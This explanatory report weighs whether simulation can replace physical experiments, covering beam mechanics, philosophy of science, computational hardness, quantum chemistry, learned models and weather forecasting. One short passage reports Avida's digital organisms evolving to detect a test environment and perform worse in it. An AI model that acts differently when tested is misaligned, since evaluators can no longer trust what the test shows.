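# Whether computer simulation can replace physical experiments in scientific and technological development

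## What would it mean for a simulation to replace an experiment?

In a physical experiment, someone intervenes on a real system, or a real sample of it, and measures the outcome. A computer simulation is a computation that steps a model of a system forward, or solves its equations, to learn how the real system would behave. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists were the first to rely on simulations, just after the Second World War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) recounts how the method has since spread through engineering, astrophysics, materials science, economics, epidemiology and medicine. Part of its attraction has always been that it might replace experiments. The mathematician John von Neumann, an early advocate of computers in physics, noted that physicists had to run many difficult experiments just to find out things that should,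 in principle, follow from theory. A good enough computer makes such experiments unnecessary because it can calculate their results from the theory. Much of the disagreement about simulation is over how many experiments are of this kind.

### A beam and its equation

Take a wooden floor beam 4 metres long, 10 centimetres wide and 20 deep, which rests on a wall at each end and has half a tonne hanging from its middle. Engineers have a formula for how far such a beam sags:

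$$\delta = \frac{PL^3}{48EI}$$

Here P is the load (about 5,000 newtons) and L is the distance between the walls. E is the stiffness of the wood, around 10 billion pascals for ordinary construction timber, and I is a number that depends only on the size and shape of the beam's cross-section. The calculated sag is 10 millimetres.

One line of arithmetic is hardly a simulation, but no simple formula covers a real floor, which has dozens of beams, with notches and screws, and people walking on it. So an engineer's program divides the floor into thousands of small pieces and calculates the forces between neighbouring pieces, moment by moment if the load moves. The result only approximates the solution of the original equations.

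The stiffness E usually comes from people who bent similar pieces of wood and measured them. A first-principles calculation would instead derive it from the basic laws of physics, in this case the quantum mechanics of the electrons and nuclei in the wood, with nothing fitted to measurements of wood. For a whole plank, this would take far more computation than is feasible. A learned model is a machine-learning model, trained on measurements or simulation output, that predicts results without solving the equations. One trained on the density, moisture, knots and breaking loads of ten thousand beams can estimate the breaking load of another beam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts simulations, which mostly build on established theory and known causes, with machine learning, which researchers often use when they do not know the causes. The two can also be combined. Developers of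 self-driving cars train their software on simulated roads, and climate scientists have tried neural networks for the cloud processes that their equations represent badly.

Engineers then have to check the program in two ways. Verification checks the mathematics. The engineer runs the program on the simple beam, checks that the answer is 10 millimetres, then makes the pieces smaller to see whether the answer settles. Validation compares the predictions with measurements of the real system, which here means hanging half a tonne from a real beam and measuring how far it bends. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) held that engineers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

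The bottleneck is most severe in extrapolation, which is prediction for cases unlike those a model was fitted to or checked against. Suppose the beam formula passes its check at half a tonne. At 5 tonnes it gives a sag of 10 centimetres. It doesn't account for breaking, and an ordinary construction beam would very probably have snapped before reaching that load. If the half tonne hangs for ten years, the formula still gives 10 millimetres because it has no term for time, but the real beam slowly sags further because wood creeps.

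### What experiments are for

Somebody had to discover that wood creeps before anyone could include creep in a model. Discovering such facts is the most celebrated job of experiments. Experiments also provide the numbers a model needs. Once engineers know that wood creeps, they can write an equation for it, but they still have to measure how fast each species creeps at each level of humidity. Another job is to show that a finished thing works. When an inspector covers a new dance floor with barrels of water before it opens, the test applies to that particular floor, including whether the builder tightened the bolts.

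Computation affects each of these jobs differently. If the known laws of physics fix the stiffness of wood, a good enough first-principles calculation could supply the number without anyone having to bend a piece of wood. No law of nature gives the tightness of a particular bolt, so someone has to inspect it or load the floor. Facts missing from a model are harder to classify, because a fact missing from one model may follow from another. The beam formula leaves out creep, but the quantum mechanics of cellulose presumably does not, and a large enough quantum mechanical calculation might have revealed creep before any carpenter noticed it. Whether an experiment made a discovery or only stood in for a calculation therefore depends partly on what people could have computed at the time.

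### Degrees of replacement

The word "replace" covers several arrangements, some of which demand much more of a simulation than others. The least demanding is screening, in which the simulation helps to choose what to test. For example, a company might compute the sag of two hundred candidate shapes for a new floor beam and build the best five. This works even if every computed sag is 20 per cent too low, as long as the ranking is about right. The company would still break real beams in tests before selling any.

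A company can also use simulation to reduce the number of tests. For example, it can break beams of three lengths, validate its program against the results, and calculate when beams of intermediate lengths would break. The reliability of those calculations depends on the size of the program's errors and on whether the new lengths fall within the tested range.

Finally, a simulation can remove the test from a project. This is already routine in house building, where hardly anybody load-tests an ordinary floor before a family moves in. Builders rely instead on calculations, which use strength figures from beams that laboratories broke years earlier. These calculations are trustworthy because the new beams are like the old ones, so a new material with no such history would need its own tests.

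### Do experiments have an advantage in principle?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether experiments inherently give better grounds for belief than simulations. Some hold that simulations literally are experiments. Beisbart prefers to say that a simulation can model a possible experiment, which seems sensible and leaves open how much to trust the simulation. The dispute matters mainly when simulations would eliminate physical tests, since few people object to using a computer to choose which candidates to test.

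The most sweeping doubts came from the earth sciences. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) considered models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those meant to support a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They took "verify" strictly, as proving a model true, and argued that proof is possible only in a closed system such as a piece of mathematics. A model of an aquifer is open because nobody knows all its inputs, and geologists typically measure the properties of rock on a much smaller scale than that of the blocks in the model. Agreement with observation does not prove the model true, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel. Modellers also calibrate, adjusting uncertain inputs until the output matches past measurements, and they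 usually have to adjust again when new data arrive. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five models whose predictions hydrologists later compared with events, and none of the predictions was accurate. They concluded that models are chiefly guides to further study, which would limit simulation to little more than helping researchers choose what to test.

The beam example supports the point Oreskes and colleagues make about cancelling errors. Sag depends on E and I only through their product, so a beam with wood a quarter stiffer than average and rot across a fifth of its width will sag the same 10 millimetres as a sound, average one. An engineer who calibrates on sag alone will then calculate a maximum stress of 7.5 million pascals in the wood, when it is really 9.4 million. But the same logic applies to load tests, since a floor that passes one can fail days later after a leak, and Oreskes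 and colleagues grant that nobody can verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind. Their argument rules out certainty but does not show that a test deserves more confidence than a calculation. Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists' writings called validation essential in some places and impossible in others. Much of that disagreement disappears if validation means checking a model for a stated purpose rather than proving it true.

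Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, used economics to argue for an advantage of experiments. A classroom trading experiment and a real market both consist of people trading, whereas a mathematical model does not, and Morgan argued that this shared material supports stronger conclusions about the world. Unexpected results from experiments can also be more useful. A model's builder can in principle trace a surprising result back to what went into the model, but an experiment can confound, meaning that it produces a result existing theory cannot explain. In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin gave participants cards with their price limits for buying or selling and let them haggle. They traded more than theory predicted, at a lower average price, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium.

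A simulated floor can surprise us. Its beams may pass every check for sag and then bounce in time with people's footsteps, a result already implied by the equations. But the simulated floor will not creep unless a programmer has included creep or something that causes it. A real beam may sink another 5 millimetres by spring and confound anyone who believes that wood is purely elastic. Morgan also warns that experimenters can constrain their subjects until only the expected can happen. This applies to wood too, since a load test that lasts five minutes will not reveal much creep.

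Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, rejected both of Morgan's grounds as general rules. On surprise, Parke describes Avida, a program in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for computing resources. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tried each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed off the improved ones. The population went on adapting anyway. The organisms had evolved a way to detect the test environment and performed worse in it. (The philosopher Adrian Currie has since defended Morgan's intuition by pointing to the source of the surprise, which in an experiment is the contact between theory and the world.)

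Parke examines the importance of shared material using Richard Lenski's twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which have been evolving in flasks since 1988. Biologists have used them to draw conclusions about mutation rates in closely related wild bacteria, an inference for which the kinship matters. They have also used them to explain bursts of change in the fossil record, though what the fossil creatures were made of hardly matters for that purpose. Wendy Parker had already argued in 2009 that relevant similarity is what counts, whether or not it is similarity of material. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* illustrates her point with the solar system, where a simulation built on good celestial mechanics represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment would.

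Wood is a good example for these critics. A matchstick cut from a clear patch of the beam is made of the same material, but snapping it gives a result that badly overstates the beam's strength, because the matchstick has no knots. A formula with a reasonable allowance for knots predicts the strength better, even though it contains no wood. However, Parke does not claim that simulations are inherently better than experiments. For a new combination of drugs, Parke would currently trust tests on mice or volunteers over a simulated body, and accepts that people can build good simulations only because of what they have learned from observation and experiment.

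Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, defends experiments without relying on the material they share with the system being studied. Roush compares an experiment and a simulation that address the same question with equal skill, unlimited computing power and, above all, the same background knowledge. Around 1909, the physicists Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms stripped of their electrons, at very thin gold foil. A few bounced almost straight back. The pattern depended on how positive charge is distributed inside an atom, which nobody knew. The experimenters did not need to know it, because the gold itself had the right distribution. Anyone simulating the experiment at that date would have had to guess the distribution, and the output would have depended on that guess. A simulator therefore needs more knowledge than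 an experimenter to answer the same question.

The claim holds only under two conditions. First, something unknown must help determine the outcome; if everything relevant is known, a simulation can be just as good. Second, the sample must be of the same kind as the target in whatever unknown respects matter. Gold atoms meet this condition, as do tyres of a single model, which is why testers can rate all of them from a few without knowing the maker's recipe for the rubber. Human livers are not alike enough for a drug's effect on one to establish its effect on all. Roush replies that our inability to experiment on planets and black holes is a practical matter and has no bearing on how valuable such an experiment would be.

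When a sound plank carries half a tonne for an hour, nothing unknown matters much, and a load test adds only reassurance that the simulation left nothing out. If a beam is held together with a new glue, nobody knows how the glue will age in damp air. But if the factory makes every beam alike, ageing a few and then breaking them can show how the whole production run will hold up, whatever the chemistry. Hand-cut oak beams in an old barn each have their own knots and rot, so breaking one reveals little about the next, and a simulation based on a scan of the next beam may well be a better guide. A load test on that beam itself, gentle enough not to break it, would still have an advantage over the simulation.

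Parke and Roush disagree less than their titles suggest. Parke objects to rankings that ignore context, and Roush ranks the methods only for a given question and explicitly sets aside the use of simulations to find experiments worth doing. Before a simulation can replace a test, someone still has to judge that nothing unknown affects the result, and the simulation alone cannot support that judgement. A program that omits creep, for example, runs just as smoothly as one that includes it. Confidence that the model leaves out nothing important has to come largely from correct predictions in similar cases, and it weakens as the cases become less similar.

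Whether simulation can replace experiments also matters for forecasts of technology developed by AI. More capable AI systems can write better simulations and train better learned models. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of machines that automate research, separates such predictive models from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results inform the next choice. If most experiments are calculations done by inconvenient physical means, or ways of choosing among candidates, then more computation and better reasoning could replace many of them. But a person or a robot will still have to run physical experiments if most of them reveal facts that no model contains, or catch faults such as a loose bolt.

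## Why can the known laws of physics not simply be computed?

In 1929, three years after Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry were completely known. He said the only difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". Computers are far more powerful now, but this is still true for nearly everything bigger than a small molecule. A calculation from these laws might in principle have revealed that wood creeps, but a four-metre floor beam contains about 10^28 electrons, and exact calculations are infeasible beyond a few dozen.

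### The exponential wall

The solution of Schrödinger's equation is called the wave function. It assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together, because electrons repel one another and the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the rest. To store a wave function in the most literal way, a computer divides space into a grid. With K points along each of the three dimensions, one electron has K³ possible places. A second electron has K³ places for each place of the first, and so on, so N electrons need

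$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even a coarse grid with 10 points per dimension then requires 10^84 numbers, which is about ten thousand times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each further electron multiplies the total by a thousand, so a computer with a million times more memory could take on two more electrons.

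Kohn (1999), in *Nobel Lecture*, called this growth an "exponential wall". Walter Kohn had shared the 1998 chemistry prize for developing density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the behaviour of electrons from their density. Kohn counted adjustable parameters instead of grid points, with at least 3 per dimension. A machine that can optimise a billion parameters gets as far as 6 electrons on this count, and cleverness might stretch that to 20. For 100 electrons the formula gives 3^300, which Kohn put at roughly 10^150. (It is nearer 10^143, but Kohn warned that only the logarithm of such estimates deserves to be taken seriously.)

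Chemists can often use fewer parameters than a brute-force calculation requires. Kohn's estimate for the hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons, is between a hundred and a hundred thousand parameters. In 1933 James and Coolidge used only 13, because they started from a wave function that already had roughly the right form. They matched the measured distance between the atoms and came within about 1 per cent of the measured binding energy.

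The wave function also contains far more information than is needed. Kohn points out that quantities such as the energy depend on only a few variables at a time. DFT therefore works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which has three coordinates however many electrons there are. In 1999, the amount of computation it required grew as the square or cube of the number of atoms. However, chemists have to approximate one term in the theory, and the quality of the approximation varies from one substance to another.

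### A million billion steps per second

Even if the forces between atoms took almost no time to compute, the number of time steps would still limit how long a process molecular dynamics can simulate. The method moves atoms under those forces in steps that must be shorter than the fastest motion in the system. That is usually the stretching of a bond to a hydrogen atom, which takes about 10 femtoseconds to go back and forth (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). Programs therefore use steps of about one femtosecond, so a simulated second takes 10^15 steps. Engineers can divide the atoms among many processors, but they cannot divide the steps in the same way, because each step starts from the positions the last one produced. At a millisecond per step, a simulated second would take more than 30,000 years.

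Special hardware speeds up simulation considerably. D. E. Shaw Research designs supercomputers solely for molecular dynamics, and its 2021 paper on the machine Anton 3 has the subtitle *Twenty Microseconds of Molecular Dynamics Simulation Before Lunch*. At that rate, simulating one second would take 50,000 mornings, or 137 years. Ten years of creep in a beam would take 3 × 10^23 steps.

Holding bonds to hydrogen atoms rigid allows time steps a few times longer, and treating several atoms as one bead allows even longer ones. Skipping the time between reactions saves the most computation. A molecule that reacts once a minute spends nearly all of that minute vibrating in place, while the reaction itself may last a picosecond, or a thousand femtoseconds. If a chemist knows the reaction's route, a program can calculate the height of the energy barrier along it and derive the rate from that. The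 barrier must be accurate, since an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes the calculated rate tenfold at room temperature. This shortcut tends to miss reactions that nobody thought of, which an experiment may reveal.

### What the hardness proofs establish

Better algorithms may not always avoid the exponential growth in computation. An algorithm is called efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as N³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution that proves a "yes" can be checked efficiently. An example is whether a delivery van can visit fifty towns in under a thousand kilometres, since a proposed route can be checked by adding up its distances. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem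 or proved that none exists, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, in which the proposed solution is a quantum state and a quantum computer checks it. Most researchers expect that even quantum computers cannot solve QMA-hard problems efficiently.

Physics contains many problems that computers probably cannot solve efficiently. Density functional theory would be exact if chemists had the exact version of the term they approximate, a single universal formula that applies to every molecule and solid. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that evaluating this formula is QMA-hard. Most experts believe that QMA-hard problems cannot be solved efficiently, even by quantum computers. If they are right, no version of the formula can be both accurate and fast to compute for every system.

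Another way to avoid storing the wave function is to sample arrangements of electrons at random. This works well when every arrangement has a positive weight. For electrons, some weights are usually negative, and the answer becomes a small difference between two large totals. If the difference is a thousandth of the totals, computing it to within 1 per cent takes about 10^10 samples. Doubling the number of electrons typically shrinks the difference to a millionth of the totals, and the same accuracy then takes about 10^16 samples. Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese proved in 2005 that this difficulty, known as the sign problem, is NP-hard, so an efficient solution that worked for every system would also give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP.

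A similar result holds for protein folding. In a simplified version of the problem, a protein is a string of beads on a grid. Some of the beads repel water, and the task is to find the fold that brings the most of them together. Two groups proved in 1998 that this task is NP-hard.

The most extreme result concerns the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest energy state. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf (2015) considered infinitely large sheets of atoms and designed the forces between the atoms to encode a computer program. Whether the sheet has a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no procedure can determine for every material whether it has a gap, however long it runs.

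All of these theorems are about the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, any efficient algorithm will fail on some instances, but a chemist may never meet one of them. Physicists have found ways to remove the sign problem from particular models. A computer could in principle calculate the gap of any finite piece of the sheet that Cubitt and colleagues designed. Many real proteins fold within a second, which would be very surprising if they were hard instances. Evolution presumably eliminated chains that could not fold reliably, and the learned model AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of a great many of the rest.

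There is also a more general reason to doubt that the worst cases matter much. If even a quantum computer would need longer than the age of the universe to find a material's lowest-energy arrangement, the material itself should not reach that arrangement in that time either. Window glass is a familiar example, since its atoms would have less energy as a crystal but never form one. An engineer who wants to know how the glass behaves does not need to find the ideal crystal. However, the behaviour of glass depends on how fast it cooled, so a simulation may have to follow the cooling, which again requires femtosecond steps.

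### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P differs from NP, NP-hard problems might take much less than exponential time. The standard assumption about their running time used to be the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of up to three switches, and at least one of those switches must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so the exponent grows in proportion to the number of switches.

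AI systems proved this false in October 2026. The first public proof came out on 26 October with OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer can check line by line. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from factors that matter little, is

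$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent still grows with n, but slightly more slowly than n itself.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea with a small example. The algorithm counts all the switch settings that obey a puzzle's rules, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. Counting is much easier if the switches fall into two groups that share no rule, because one can count the valid settings of each group separately and multiply the two counts. Hard puzzles don't split like this, so the algorithm embeds the puzzle in a family of related puzzles, one for each position of a dial T. The original puzzle is at T = 0, and at certain other positions the puzzle nearly splits into small groups.

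The example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. As the dial turns, switch 3 gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the rules no longer share a switch, so the puzzle splits into two easy counts that multiply to give 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to T = 0 gives the correct count of 5. Large puzzles have curves instead of a straight line, and most of the work is calculating enough slopes and higher rates of change to determine the curve.

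This has no practical benefit. If the constant hidden in the formula were 1, a puzzle with a million switches would take about 2^706,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 3, the algorithm would be faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10^126 switches. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and rules, a number with almost 40,000 digits. The guaranteed running time falls below that of trying every setting only for even larger inputs. Dias and Lima find that when the number of rules per switch is limited, this happens once the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

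In theory the change is large. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow set out the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many claims that a problem needs a certain amount of time assumed the hypothesis and have now lost their support, though they may still be true. One of them was that trying every group of k people is close to the best possible way to find k mutual acquaintances among n people. Fortnow also notes that the new algorithm does not help with many other problems in NP, including the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many switches.

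Some of the lost lower bounds are easy to recover in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) but allows the new running time. The paper proves that many of the old lower bounds follow from this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents.

The theorems about DFT and the sign problem do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They show that those tasks are at least as hard as every problem in QMA or NP, and P versus NP was still open when Fortnow returned to the subject in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The further claim that the hardest cases in physics must take exponential time has lost support. The episode should also make people a little less confident about computational hardness in general. Researchers believed the hypothesis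 largely because decades of effort had produced no better algorithm, and belief that P differs from NP rests partly on the same kind of evidence.

Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the one that practical 3-SAT programs already use, which derives a new rule from each dead end it reaches. Such programs routinely check computer chip designs by solving problems with hundreds of thousands of true-or-false variables or more. They have no good guarantee on running time in the worst case, but chip designs are seldom close to it.

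### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could avoid the storage problem. Describing the state of n qubits, its basic units, takes up to 2^n numbers, so about 280 qubits could hold the 10^84 numbers for table salt. Getting an answer out is harder, because a measurement returns one arrangement of the electrons, picked at random, and destroys the rest of the information. To find the lowest energy of a molecule, the usual method starts the machine in a guess at the lowest-energy state, lets it evolve, and determines the energy from the frequency of the evolution. The chance that this gives the lowest energy rather than a higher one is the square of the overlap between the guess and the true lowest-energy state.

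An example in Kohn's lecture, meant for ordinary computers, shows how this can go wrong. If a guess for a single ten-electron molecule has an overlap of 99 per cent, the overlap for a hundred such molecules together is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. For a thousand it is 0.004 per cent, and the chance of success is about two in a billion. A chemist could compute separate molecules one at a time, but couldn't do the same with the atoms in a large metal cluster, because their electrons all affect one another.

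*Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined clusters of iron and sulphur, among other systems. Simple starting guesses for the quantum computation got rapidly worse as the clusters gained metal atoms. Better guesses tend to come from good calculations on ordinary computers, and where such calculations exist, they may well be able to solve the problem without a quantum computer. The paper concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry, although a smaller advantage remained plausible. Supporters of quantum computing can fairly reply that a smaller advantage might still turn a century of computing into a week, and that the performance of ordinary methods on large, difficult molecules is itself extrapolated from smaller ones.

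The favourite test case is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In 2021 a group that included Google researchers estimated that a quantum computer would need about four million physical qubits and four days to find the lowest energy of a standard model of the cluster. Most of those qubits would correct errors. In 2025 the company Alice & Bob estimated that about 100,000 of its own type of qubit would be enough.

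*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) then reported reaching chemical accuracy, an error of no more than about 1 kilocalorie per mole, on ordinary computers. This removes the best-known example of a molecule that seemed to need a quantum computer, though a larger cluster might still need one. Chemical accuracy here is a matter of verification, because it measures how accurately the calculation solves the model. The model leaves out most of the surrounding protein, and only validation against experiment can show how well it represents the real cofactor.

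Quantum computers have a stronger case in simulating how a quantum system changes over time. The computation they need grows modestly with the size of the system, and no known method for ordinary computers does as well in general. *Updates!*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an experiment in which physicists used a 103-qubit processor to measure how a disturbance spreads through many interacting particles. They claimed a speed-up, which others could check, over the best ordinary methods. Aaronson called it a great step towards a useful task, if true, "for some definition of 'useful'". The calculation was not about a molecule. Simulating long stretches of time would still take a lot of computation, since the work generally grows at least in proportion to the time simulated.

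### Learned models

To build a learned model of molecules, researchers typically run DFT on many thousands of arrangements of atoms and train a neural network to predict the energies and forces from the positions. The network then supplies the forces for molecular dynamics with a small fraction of the computation DFT would need. This works partly because what happens at one point in a material depends mostly on its near surroundings, a property Kohn called "nearsightedness". A network can therefore learn from small groups of atoms and add up their contributions in a large one. The simulation still advances in femtosecond steps, although each step takes less computation.

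A learned model still needs the slow calculations to produce its training data. Suppose each simulation takes an hour, training requires 10,000 of them, and the learned model is 600 times faster. For fewer than 10,000 results, running the simulation directly takes less time. A million results would take a million hours to simulate. With the learned model, they would take 10,000 hours for the training data and about 1,700 for the predictions, plus the time for the training itself. The overall speedup is about 85 times, and it approaches 600 only after many millions of predictions.

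In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) measured such trades across science, using 2,507 comparisons between AI and other methods in 27 disciplines, from papers published between 2000 and early 2025. Where AI replaced scientific computing, which includes most of what this report calls simulation, it was better and cheaper in 41.1 per cent of comparisons, cheaper but worse in 44.8 per cent, and worse and more expensive in 7.4 per cent. The average cost was about 614 times lower. In one typical trade, a neural network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but the average error rose from 18 to 22 per cent.

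AI has increasingly outperformed scientific computing while using less computation. It did both in 22.2 per cent of the comparisons from before 2012, 30.5 per cent of those from 2016 to 2019, and 49.5 per cent of those from 2020 to 2024. The share also varied by field, from 38.3 per cent in the earth and space sciences to 21.7 per cent in the physical modelling sciences, although AI was compared with almost the same mix of simulations and statistical methods in both.

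These figures probably overstate AI's advantage. The people who publish a comparison have often built the AI system themselves, and may not have tried hard to make the older method fast. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim checked 76 papers that reported beating standard solvers on equations related to fluid flow, and judged that 60 had used a weak competitor. Some papers also report only the time per prediction, which leaves out the computation needed to produce the training data. However, the comparisons stop in early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

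A network trained on DFT results also reproduces DFT's errors. If DFT underestimates a barrier by 5 kilocalories per mole, a perfect copy will too, and training it on more DFT data will not correct the error. The network also adds errors of its own, which tend to be largest when it extrapolates beyond its training data. The molecules that DFT handles badly are often those for which more accurate calculations take the most computing time, so good training data are scarcest for these molecules.

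A learned model can become more accurate than a simulation only by learning from a better source, either measurements or a simulation that takes more computation. The neural networks that now rival the leading weather forecasting systems learned from decades of past weather, which meteorologists had reconstructed from weather station, balloon and satellite readings.

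## How far do chaos and missing measurements limit prediction?

A simulation needs a starting point as well as equations. To forecast the weather, a computer has to begin with the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity throughout the atmosphere. Instruments measure these only in some places, and with small errors. A faster computer can solve the equations more accurately, but it still starts from the same measurements.

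### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's ordinary variation. While an error is small, it roughly follows

$$e(t) = e_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here e₀ is the starting error, t is the time and λ is the growth rate. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Suppose the temperatures in a forecast start out wrong by half a degree, and the forecast becomes useless once they are wrong by 4 degrees. That takes three doublings, or six days. Measurements ten times more accurate would cut the starting error to 0.05 degrees, and the forecast would last about 6.6 days longer, or 12.6 days in total. The next tenfold improvement would add only another 6.6 days. To add 30 days, the measurements would have to be about 33,000 times more accurate.

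Errors in real forecasts may grow faster than this. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a conventional physics-based model called ICON from several starting states that differed by amounts typical of today's measurement errors. The resulting differences in high-altitude wind doubled about every 20 hours. At that rate, measurements ten times more accurate would extend a forecast's useful range by less than three days.

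### Why weather may have a fixed limit

Exponential error growth sets no final limit on prediction, since better measurements always extend the forecast by some time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather is harder to predict than exponential growth implies. Air moves in eddies of every size, from gusts to storm systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. An error in a small eddy soon disturbs eddies twice as big, and those disturb eddies twice as big again.

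A scaling argument in lecture slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, shows how this leads to a limit. If the energy of the eddies falls off with size in the way Lorenz assumed, each step up takes 0.63 times as long as the step after it. Suppose the last step, to eddies 5,000 kilometres across, takes five days. Counting back from there, the total number of days is

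$$5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.63} \approx 13.5$$

The total time stays finite however many steps there are. An error that starts in eddies 5 kilometres across takes ten steps, or 13.4 days in total. Perfect measurements of everything smaller would add only about three hours.

Lorenz (1969) concluded in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that such a flow may obey deterministic laws and still be "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Lorenz (1975) explained that if we cannot tell from observations which of several starting states is the true one, we have no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

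The argument depends on how energy is spread among eddies of different sizes. If the energy falls off steeply enough towards smaller eddies, the steps stop getting shorter and the limit on prediction disappears. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that doesn't suit large weather systems.

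Detailed simulations do, however, show a limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran the weather model ICON with smaller and smaller starting errors, down to a thousandth of today's. Until the errors reached about a tenth of today's, each reduction lengthened the forecast by as much as exponential error growth would imply. Further reductions helped less and less, and the forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Tiny errors grow fastest in storm clouds, where they can completely change the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards and eventually alter weather across the planet. Selz and Craig call this the butterfly effect.

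Today's forecasts have not reached that limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and suggested that errors in large-scale weather patterns may often reduce forecast accuracy more than errors that spread upward from the smallest eddies. Better measurements of the large patterns could therefore extend forecasts by days.

### Forecasting hurricanes

Learned weather models use the same kind of starting measurements. A network takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and then uses that prediction as the next input. It is usually trained on about 40 years of data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting by finding a past day almost identical to today would need about 10^30 years of records. Neural networks instead learn how weather typically changes,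 and can apply what they learn from one region to another.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. Its three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position had errors up to 30 per cent smaller than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

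Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there.

Learned models still make some poor forecasts. The European Centre's AI model had predicted storm strength less accurately than long-term averages, but in August its developers introduced a correction that cut the error by two thirds in tests on 2025 storms. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story, Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's predicted path or strength from one run to the next. Forecasters therefore compare and blend several models. Brown also says physics-based models provided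 the baseline for training the AI models.

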